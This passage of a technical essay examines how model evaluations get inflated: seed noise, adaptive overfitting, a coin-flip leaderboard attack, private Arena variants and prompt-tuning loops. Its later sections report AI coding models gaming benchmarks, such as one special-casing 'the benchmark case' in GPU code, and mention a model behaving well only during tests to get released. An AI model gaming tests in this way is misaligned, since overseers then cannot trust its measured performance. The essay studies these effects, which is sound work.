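Which algorithm is better can depend on the number of runs, so Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting results for every number of runs up to the total a team has tried. *Show Your Work* (2019) estimates the expected best validation score from *K* runs and plots it against *K*. At *K* = 1 this is the average score, and at higher *K* it is the score a developer with a larger budget could expect from their best run. The runs usually differ in settings such as the learning rate as well as in seed.

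Suppose a team has five runs that score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 74. The average is 65.2. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and the higher score in each pair averages 68.4, so this is the estimate for *K* = 2. In general, with *n* scores in ascending order *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and C(*n*, *K*) for the number of ways to choose *K* runs from *n*,

expected best of *K* = Σ *v*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *K* − 1) / C(*n*, *K*)

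The fraction is the share of all groups of size *K* in which run *i* comes out on top.

Dodge and colleagues originally used a different calculation, which lets the same run appear more than once in a group. In the example, it gives 67.8 instead of 68.4. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased replacement.

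In the case studies in *Show Your Work*, which model performed best repeatedly depended on the search budget. Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much searching it would take to match the results in two published papers, and their estimates varied drastically. A single best score hides this because readers can't tell how many runs it came from.

The curve is built from measured validation scores, so the winner's curse still affects it, and the model selected by the search needs a fresh test.

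### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Like an agent learning to play Atari games, the model generates its own training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that this sampling may add to the randomness that comes from the order of the data and the initial weights.

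A language model's answers also vary when the same test is repeated, and the benchmarks are often small. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each. They changed only the seed for sampling answers and did not retrain the models. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, most of all on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 competition problems respectively. One extra correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points. Running the same test on different computer clusters changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

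Several research groups had reported gains from training one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with reinforcement learning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models under uniform conditions, the gains fell within the range of scores that the original model produced. Reinforcement learning did more for models that started from Qwen2.5 Math, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, gave steadier improvements. These are small models from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning works on larger ones, but the statistical problem is the same for any model on a 30-question test.

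Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs on such small sets. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two averages of five runs may differ on AIME 2025. Combining several benchmarks also helps. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with three evaluation seeds and eight answers to each question. The model's score on one contest ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, while its average over four contests ranged from 34.0% to 35.3%. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Verma describes a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500 questions.

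Testing one model repeatedly does not show how it would score if someone trained it again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". In 2026 several groups trained language models with three seeds each, and the spread in their results depended heavily on the training recipe.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve a small Qwen model in five subjects. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) cover methods in which models learn from their own output.

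| Study | Spread over three training seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 4.4 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | at most 1.2 |
| *Consensus as Privileged Context* | 0.3 |

In the last of these studies, scores from retesting an unchanged model had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the three training runs may not have differed. Choosing the best of them would have barely raised the reported score. Training had raised the score on AIME 2024 by about 12 points, so seed noise did not cast doubt on the main result.

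Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the opposite experience. They spent weeks comparing training data and building new collections before they retrained one configuration with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. They put the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the choice of questions accounts for no more than about 15% of the variance between runs, and most of the rest comes from training, which an error bar based only on the number of questions leaves out.

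They also worked out how many seeds a reliable comparison would need. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes 90% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

*n* = 2 × (3.24 × *σ* / Δ)²

seeds, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. With *σ* at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 seeds per recipe and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. They could not afford either.

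Three runs give only a rough estimate of *σ*, and this one depends heavily on the single low-scoring run. That run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and did much worse at logic. The other two were practically tied, so a developer who kept the top scorer would have avoided a bad run but not found an exceptional one. All three models reasoned in Greek, as the training intended, so the seed had no visible effect on that behaviour.

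These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so an unstable reward cannot explain the failed run. Reinforcement learning also does not always produce a large spread. The evidence does not support a single figure for seed noise in language models, so a team must repeat some of its own runs to learn how much they differ.

Whether selection helps depends on the test used to choose. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Claude Code's final models averaged 58.7% in mathematics across three seeds, while the checkpoints with the best scores on a proxy test averaged 61.0%. The selected checkpoints were better on average in all five subjects, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. They were still worse at mathematics than the starting model, which scored 65.3%, so selection made up only part of the loss from training.

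Nguyen and colleagues found less benefit. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics and chose checkpoints by reward on separate problems of the same kind. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one in only 6 of 12 comparisons on four harder benchmarks.

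## What happens when the same test is used again and again

Adaptive overfitting builds up when a developer uses earlier scores on a test to decide what to try next on the same test. It can inflate scores far more than the winner's curse from a single choice, although researchers who looked for it in well-known benchmarks found very little.

Suppose a team has 500 safety prompts and tries ten changes to its recipe. None of the changes has a real effect, but each moves the score on these particular prompts up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. If the team keeps only the best change, its apparent gain is about 1.5 points. If the team keeps every change that raised the score, it will keep about five, and their apparent gains will average 0.8 points. If the effects add up, the combined recipe scores four points higher than the original even though it is no better.

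### Fixed and adaptive queries

Statisticians call each request for a score a query. Queries are adaptive if the choice of what to test depends on earlier scores.

Suppose a team fixes *k* models before seeing any results and tests them all on the same *N* items. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance that one model's score is off by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*ε*²*N*). The chance that any of the *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

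*ε* = √(ln(40*k*) / 2*N*)

For *k* models and *N* prompts, the possible error is of order √(log *k* / *N*), so it grows slowly as the number of models increases. With 500 prompts, the team can be 95% confident that the scores of 20 models are all within about 8 points of their long-run values. For 20,000 models, the margin is about 12 points.

This argument fails for adaptive queries, because the later models depend on the test items through the earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains how to repair it by counting every model the team might have tested. A test with 500 pass-or-fail items has 501 possible scores. If the team would respond differently to each, there are 501 possible second models, 501² possible third models and 501¹⁹ possible twentieth models. A guarantee has to cover all of them, and the logarithm of 501¹⁹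 is 19 × ln 501. The number of queries, *k*, is now outside the logarithm, so the margin of error is of order √(*k* / *N*), ignoring a factor that depends on log *N*. For 20 models on 500 prompts, the guaranteed margin widens from 8 points to about 35.

Both margins are upper limits, so they are poor estimates of the error a team should expect, but they are useful for working out how large a test must be. Doubling the number of adaptive queries requires roughly twice as many items to keep the same guarantee, whereas doubling the number of fixed queries requires only a few more.

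Dwork and colleagues recognised the problem in 2015 and proposed ways to answer more adaptive queries safely, such as adding noise to the scores. But under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no efficient method can use a test of *N* examples to give accurate scores for many more than *N*² adaptively chosen models (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*).

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

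Blum and Hardt describe a realistic procedure that comes near the adaptive limit and requires no knowledge of the task. Their setting is a competition on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predicted labels for a set of items whose true labels are secret. A public leaderboard scores each submission on some of the labels during the competition, and a private leaderboard uses the rest to decide the final ranking.

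If every label is either 0 or 1, the attack has four steps:

1. Fill in *k* lists of labels by flipping a coin for each item.
2. Submit every list and note its score.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 labels on the public leaderboard, a list that survives step 3 is right on about 50.6% of them. That edge is luck, but it is luck on exactly the items that the leaderboard uses. A majority vote turns many tiny edges into a large one, much as a big jury of barely competent jurors can reach a reliable verdict. About *k*/2 lists survive, and a normal approximation gives the expected score of the vote as

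expected score = Φ(0.56 × √(*k* / *N*))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table compares this with simply keeping the best list.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The best single list's score barely improves after the first hundred lists, because its advantage grows with the logarithm of *k*. The vote's score keeps rising. Both would score 50% on any other items.

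Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. The attack works without knowing which 4,000 those are. The leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, but the final list scored close to chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack.

Only the last submission in this procedure depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can do a lot of damage if it combines many results. The team that merged its five lucky recipe changes did something similar, although it wasn't flipping coins. Mania and colleagues compare the attack to the common practice of ensembling the models that scored well.

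### New images for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years. If reuse did as much harm as the theory allows, much of the reported progress could have been false. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

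The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same source collection and had two graduate students label them. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs from around the same time as the originals, paid at least ten online workers to judge each one, and kept 10,000. They then used both the old and new images to test models from a decade of research.

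Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, sampling noise explains about one point at most. The rest could come from severe adaptive overfitting, but the drops alone don't establish that.

The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop in scores. Later models came after more years of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have inflated their scores most, and their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on new images. Instead, the lead grew. On ImageNet, the 2012 network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which widened the gap between them from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test, and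 the ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues think their new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had matched to their category. All three sets contained correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it. A small difference in how people pick images can therefore produce the whole drop.

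The study rules out the most damaging kind of overfitting, in which apparent progress is not real, but not a roughly constant inflation of every model's score. A small amount of overfitting in the later models could also have gone unnoticed, because harder images give strong models more room to widen their lead. Settling this would take a test set drawn from the original collection at the start and kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for these benchmarks.

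### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come close to that ideal because the private leaderboard is a hidden test that determines the result once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in 120 competitions, covering many kinds of data and models, and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

Blum and Hardt examined a contest on predicting the quality of photographs, in which about 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions and the public leaderboard had 3,600 items. For that many adaptive queries, √(*k* / *N*) is 0.7, so the theory allows almost any error. But the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

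*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of fifteen years of competitions, also found that public and private scores usually move together, but it plots some exceptions. In one competition, public scores approached perfection over time while private scores improved only slightly.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers extract much less information from a test than in the worst case. The coin-flip attack uses every score, while a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns much less about the individual items. Blum and Hardt proved that a leaderboard can stay accurate through a very large number of submissions if it reveals a score only when it is a clear improvement, and they suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using such a leaderboard.

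Recht and colleagues add that ordinary training produces a limited range of models. A neural network could in principle have any weights, including weights that happen to suit the test, but developers only test networks that came out of standard training on a fixed training set.

Mania and colleagues measured how limited that range is. For all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, they checked how often both models were right or both were wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made mistakes independently. Much of the noise in their scores is therefore shared, which limits overfitting when a test is reused, just as it weakens the winner's curse in a single choice.

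They also calculated how many models could be tested on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test set before there was a 5% chance that at least one score would be off by more than a percentage point. The standard argument allows about 257,000 models. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that about fourfold, and a further assumption, which real models satisfy only roughly, raises it to about 100 million. These figures apply to models fixed in advance. When developers use earlier test results to choose which models to test next, the proof gives a better guarantee only if all the models they might have tested fall into a limited number of groups of similar models.

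Feldman and colleagues also suggest that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. With 1,000 categories, a random guess is almost always wrong, so the coin-flip attack progresses much more slowly than it does with two labels.

### Small safety tests and automated search

None of these studies looked at safety tests, and some of the explanations apply less well to them. The clearest difference is the size of the test. Reuse has to be extreme before it matters on a test of 50,000 images, but on a test of 500 prompts, a model that handles 92% of prompts safely gets a score that is off by more than a point about 40% of the time, even before any reuse. Some private tests are smaller still. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000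 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even if the entrants had fixed all 10,000 submissions in advance, the guaranteed margin of error would be about 25 points.

A safety test also tends to have only two outcomes per prompt. Developers already know the right answer to a harmful request, which is nearly always some form of refusal, so the new information they get from the test is where the model fails. On a test of 500 prompts, the score alone gives them at most about 9 bits of information. A developer who reads the failed answers learns the result on every prompt, up to 500 bits, and can add training examples that resemble the failures. Kaggle contestants see only the score, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when developers study each failure.

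Similarity between models may offer some protection when a test is reused, and twenty runs from one recipe are probably more alike than 66 networks from different research groups. But the protection depends on how much the models' failures overlap. Two models that each fail 5% of prompts will agree on at least 90% of them even if they never fail the same prompt, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of overlap. Mania and colleagues also left open whether their finding extends beyond image classification.

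It's less clear whether automated search makes the problem worse. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for good network designs, and the 20 designs it rated highest agreed on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. So an automated search can stay within a narrow family of models. But a program can run far more tests than a person and use every result, so the explanation based on human habits no longer holds. A language model that reads its failures and writes the next attempt might also try a much wider range of things than a program choosing from a list of network designs.

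### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

More recent evidence comes from language models, whose developers have strong commercial reasons to score well. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several variants of a model there before release and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

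Testing several variants and keeping the best score gives a company an advantage over a rival that submits one model, even if the company learns nothing between attempts. If all 27 variants had been equally good, with independent noise, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. Readers of the leaderboard could not have corrected for this because they did not know how many variants had been tested.

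New votes would remove that advantage, but a company with repeated access also learns what Arena voters ask and which answers they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data collected on the Arena. In its experiments, even a limited amount of extra Arena data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set chosen because its prompts are similar to the Arena's. This improvement would persist on fresh Arena prompts, so it belongs to *t*, the part of a score that comes from fitting one kind of test. The experiments do not show how much of any real model's rank came from such fitting.

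### Instructions tuned on 16 questions

Many programs now improve a language model system automatically by proposing a new instruction, testing it and keeping it if it scores better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this adaptive benchmarking. They note that a reported score might be used to judge which candidate looked best on the questions used in the search, or to estimate how well the result would do on new questions if someone ran the whole search again. Users usually want to know the second. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models, whether tuning appeared to help could depend on which of the two was measured.

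Hu and Tang, whose data on single choices supported the formula for the winner's curse, also followed such loops over many rounds. In the main experiment, whose plan they wrote down in advance, small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program tested these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The selection set stayed the same throughout. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set only made the test scores more precise. They calculated the held-out score on another 600 questions.

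The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final inflation, 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
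| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, selection scores rose by 12.5 points in loops with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A developer who saw only the selection scores could not have distinguished these loops from the ones on TREC, where much of the progress was real.

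The inflation grew over the rounds, as expected from adaptive overfitting. It averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, across all settings with 16 questions and after adjusting for how easy each set was for the original instruction. More than half of it was present within the first three rounds, and the growth slowed later.

A larger set also produced better instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, because the program made fewer mistakes about which version to keep. It had no clear benefit on GSM8K, where the loops found little to improve.

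The starting instructions were a single short sentence, which left a lot of room for improvement. Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good. In the first four runs with 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. A team refining a mature training recipe has also made most of the easy improvements already, so a larger share of any apparent gain is likely to be noise.

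Published tools had the same problem. GEPA, a program that rewrites instructions after examining failures, improved its score on 16 validation questions by 38.8 points on TREC, of which 19.2 were real, and by 18.8 on Banking77, of which 1.2 were real. With 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But GEPA's real gains were no larger, because each test used 16 times as many questions and the program could try far fewer instructions on the same budget. A small test can therefore be reasonable for finding better instructions even when its scores are useless for reporting progress.

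A team that trains whole models will usually complete fewer rounds than these programs did, because training a model costs much more than rewriting an instruction.

### The lucky incumbent

The growth of inflation slows, perhaps because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to replace, even with a better one. Suppose the current instruction, the incumbent, is right 61% of the time in general but answered 12 of the 16 selection questions correctly, or 75%. A new version that is right 66% of the time needs at least 13 correct answers to replace it. If the new version's luck is independent of the incumbent's, the chance of that is about 15%. If both were tested on 16 fresh questions, the new version would score higher a little over half the time.

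Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The incumbent's good luck in effect raises the score that later versions must beat, which keeps out some harmful changes but also blocks some good ones. The effect is weaker if the new versions inherit the incumbent's luck, which is plausible because they are rewrites of the same text.

Some of the results fit this account. Using estimates from earlier runs, Hu and Tang predicted how much the measured gain from each accepted change would overstate its real benefit if the questions were fresh. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the prediction was 9.0 points and the average overstatement was 9.1. For changes that replaced an incumbent already selected on the same questions, the prediction was 9.7 and the overstatement only 5.2. Lock-in would produce this gap, because an incumbent's lucky score reduces the measured gain of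 each later candidate.

It is much less certain whether lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements. In a set of runs that also scored every candidate on the held-out test, 16% of the candidates in the last ten rounds beat the incumbent on held-out questions, but only 1.7% beat it on the selection set. Nearly all of the 16% were better by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of the held-out test, so they may not have been improvements. Only 2.3% were better by more than that. These runs also used 256 selection questions, enough that lucky scores did little to protect incumbents.

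A direct test of lock-in is to draw new selection questions in every round, so that the incumbent loses its advantage. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, and the final gain did not increase. That is too little data to rule out lock-in, and they conclude only that their results are consistent with it. They did not isolate lock-in as a cause or measure its size, because they could not tell how much luck the later candidates shared with the incumbent.

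When a team is choosing training runs, lock-in can arise only if a new model has to beat the old one's score. If two of the best model's 95 points come from luck on the 500 prompts, a new model that is truly one point better will on average score one point lower, and the team will probably discard it. A fixed pass mark doesn't rise when the best model gets a lucky score, but for the same reason it doesn't slow the inflation. If the team keeps adjusting its recipe to the same prompts, the mark will get easier to reach with each attempt.

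## Selection that rewards fitting the test itself

Fresh prompts correct for luck, but scores still include both the safety the team wants (*q*) and the part that comes from fitting the test (*t*). Selecting runs by score can therefore favor those that fit the test best.

In the example of 20 runs tested on 200 prompts each, 2.56 points of the winner's lead over the average run were not luck. Suppose *q* and *t* are independent, with standard deviations between runs of 1 and 1.73 points. Each contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance, so the winner is only 0.64 points safer than the average run. The other 1.92 points come from fitting the test and would also appear in a held-out score.

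The result is worse if the runs that fit the test best tend to be less safe. For normal distributions,

expected lead in *q* = *k*(*K*) × (*σ*² + *c*) / *S*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *q*, *c* is the covariance of *q* and *t*, and *S* is the standard deviation of the measured scores. If *c* is negative and larger in size than *σ*², the winner is on average less safe than a run picked at random. With standard deviations of 1 point for *q* and 2 points for *t*, and a correlation of −0.75 between them, it is 0.37 points less safe.

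### The types of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail to track a goal. It considers someone who has a goal, can observe only the metric, and keeps the options that score above a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean, as in the winner's curse. The 20 runs with independent *q* and *t* are another example, because *t* acts as noise that fresh prompts don't remove. Every imperfect metric has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate.

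Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection reaches options unlike those for which the metric was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as usual. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more harmful prompts in a safety test may have better judgement, but a model that refuses every request scores 100%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal determines which form applies. This fits the results of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed errors.

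Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a metric in a way that doesn't improve the goal, as when a teacher trains pupils in test-taking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give long answers high scores. Optimising for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

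Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A model that behaved well only during tests, to get released, would be another example.

Choosing among finished runs is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires the developer to change something, for example by adding training examples that resemble the prompts a model failed.

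### An experiment with GPU programs

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often selection rewards fitting the test when language models write the candidates. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up programs for the graphics processor of an Apple M1 Pro chip, on 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

Each search began with a working program. In every round, the model saw the task description, the best program so far and feedback on its last attempt, and then wrote a new version. The testing software ran this version on a few settings, typically three input sizes, and scored it zero if any output was wrong. Otherwise the score was the program's average speed as a fraction of what the hardware allows. A new program replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the final program on a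 setting kept out of the search, such as a new size or a different kind of arithmetic.

The task descriptions required programs that worked for any setting, and no prompt asked the models to game the test. Of 65 searches, 53 ended with a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of those 53 searches (30%), the program was less than 5% faster on the hidden setting, slower than the original, or wrong.

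Luck in the timing explains little of this. Gallego timed four of the starting programs repeatedly, and for three of them the scores had a standard deviation of 0.6% or less. (For the fourth it was about 10%.)

| What happened on the hidden setting | Wins | Example | Speed on measured settings | Speed on hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's fast code didn't help there | 9 | Claude Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
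| Untested code gave wrong results | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, LogUp | 36.5× | wrong output |
| The method suited only the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sorting | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| There was no room for improvement | 2 | Claude Opus 4.7, wave equation | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| The program had code for a disclosed hidden setting | 4, all of which passed | GPT-5.5, Kyber | 3.92× | 4.08× |

Speeds are relative to the starting program. The last row is not part of the 16.

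Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies tables of numbers. All the measured settings used two tables, and the hidden setting used three. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote optimised code for two tables, which it called "the benchmark case", and slower general code for any other number. The task description forbade hard-coding such values. The code met this rule because it read the number of tables at run time and then checked whether it was two.

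A program can fit the measured settings without any such check. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that the program used three times in each thread on the measured settings and 15 times on the hidden setting. On the hidden setting, the 15 copies used up the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at 0.34 times its starting speed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the hidden setting in ten rounds.

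**Errors in untested code.** In LogUp, a method for proving that values come from a given table, the hidden setting used a different number system from the measured settings. Gemini wrote code for both systems, but a constant in the untested code was wrong by 5 in about nine billion, which made its output wrong. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its program was 46 times faster on the measured settings and 27 times faster on the hidden one.

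In the bucket-sorting task, where the program adds points to numbered buckets, Gemini chose a method that suited the measured data. Points in that data were spread evenly, so Gemini made a single worker responsible for each bucket. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points went to one bucket, and that bucket's worker delayed the rest.

**Code written for a leaked setting.** Three of the cryptography task descriptions gave away the hidden setting by mistake. Kyber, an encryption standard, does its arithmetic modulo 3329, and the description listed the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each number. Four of these programs passed the hidden test, so Gallego counts them among the 37 wins that transferred. If those four are not counted as transferring, the total is 33 of the 53 wins (62%).

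Sorting the programs into types required judgement, unlike measuring their speeds. An AI grader, Claude Fable 5, sorted them and had to cite specific code or measurements for each decision. A second AI grader, which had not seen those decisions, agreed on 15 of 21 programs.

The 30% figure is rough because Gallego ran one search for each model and task. When he repeated three of the searches, the sumcheck search again produced a program that ran at 0.89 times its starting speed on the hidden setting, but through a different shortcut. Another search found no improvement the second time.

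Other searches have had very different results. *AVO* (2026) describes coding agents that evolved GPU programs for attention, a central calculation in language models. The final programs kept their speed advantage across 80 combinations of input size and other settings, most of which the search had never measured. *DualEvolve* (2026), on automated design of recommendation systems, reports two searches under full disclosure. One used shortcuts in 25 of its 28 designs and scored 1.6961 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while the other used no shortcuts.

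### Removing the disclosed settings

To find out whether the task descriptions had caused the models to write code for the hidden settings, Gallego repeated the three affected tasks with each model, once with the original description and once with a description that omitted the hidden setting.

With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs contained code written specifically for the hidden setting. When the descriptions left that setting out, all four cases disappeared but a new one appeared. GPT-5.5 wrote code for a hash width of 32 bytes, a standard size it could have known from public documents. It also optimised the code for the other widths, and the program was 20.8 times faster on the hidden setting. Keeping a test secret therefore protects it only if nobody can guess what it contains, which is a problem for safety tests built from well-known attacks.

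Disclosure had little effect on how many programs passed, with seven of nine passing with it and eight of nine without it. In two of the three tasks, general code did about as well on the hidden setting as specialised code. The exception was GPT-5.5's Kyber program, which ran at 2.31 times its starting speed on the hidden setting with disclosure and at 0.68 times without it. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had concealed a failure to generalise. That may be right, but one pair of runs is weak evidence, especially since the other two models both failed on the same task with disclosure and more than doubled the starting speed without it.

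### Which cases count as gaming

The sumcheck program is a clear case of evaluation gaming, but others are harder to judge.

One example is a model that refuses dangerous requests only in the benchmark's wording, like the earlier model that reacted to stock jailbreak phrases. This counts as gaming, even if nobody planned it, because the higher score doesn't reflect safer behaviour in actual use. Training can tie refusals to wording in this way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the harmless parts of harmful requests from a model's safety training. The model refused these parts less often as rewording made them less like the training requests. Because they were harmless, refusing them less often was correct, so the result doesn't establish that the model would help with a reworded dangerous request.

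A model may also learn a rule that holds in the test but not more widely. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from experiments that select programs by their scores over many generations. In one, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had unintentionally alternated food and poison, and the best networks ignored the objects themselves and treated each one as the opposite of the last. This rule worked in every trial, but using it was still gaming, because the experiment was about learning to tell food from poison.

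Whether a narrow rule counts as gaming depends on where people will use the model. The rule for food and poison would be a good solution in a world where the two really did alternate, and the sumcheck program would be an improvement for a company that only ever multiplies two tables. A model that learns to refuse any request naming a particular nerve agent is safer against those requests, so part of its gain belongs to *q*. The rest belongs to *t* if such requests are more common in the test than in actual use.

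A real gain may not appear on a second test if that test leaves little room for improvement, so a missing gain isn't always a sign of gaming. On the wave-equation task, the starting program already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden setting, so no program could have been much faster. A safety test that nearly every model passes has the same weakness.

Gemini's wrong constant in LogUp is a borderline case. Gallego's taxonomy treats it as a way of fitting the test, but it is better described as an undetected bug, since it did not raise the score and survived because no test ran that part of the code. The other program that gave wrong results is closer to gaming. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fast code for problems of size 8, 16 and 32 and sent every other size to the code for 32. Fixing the sizes raised the score but also caused the wrong output at the hidden size of 24.

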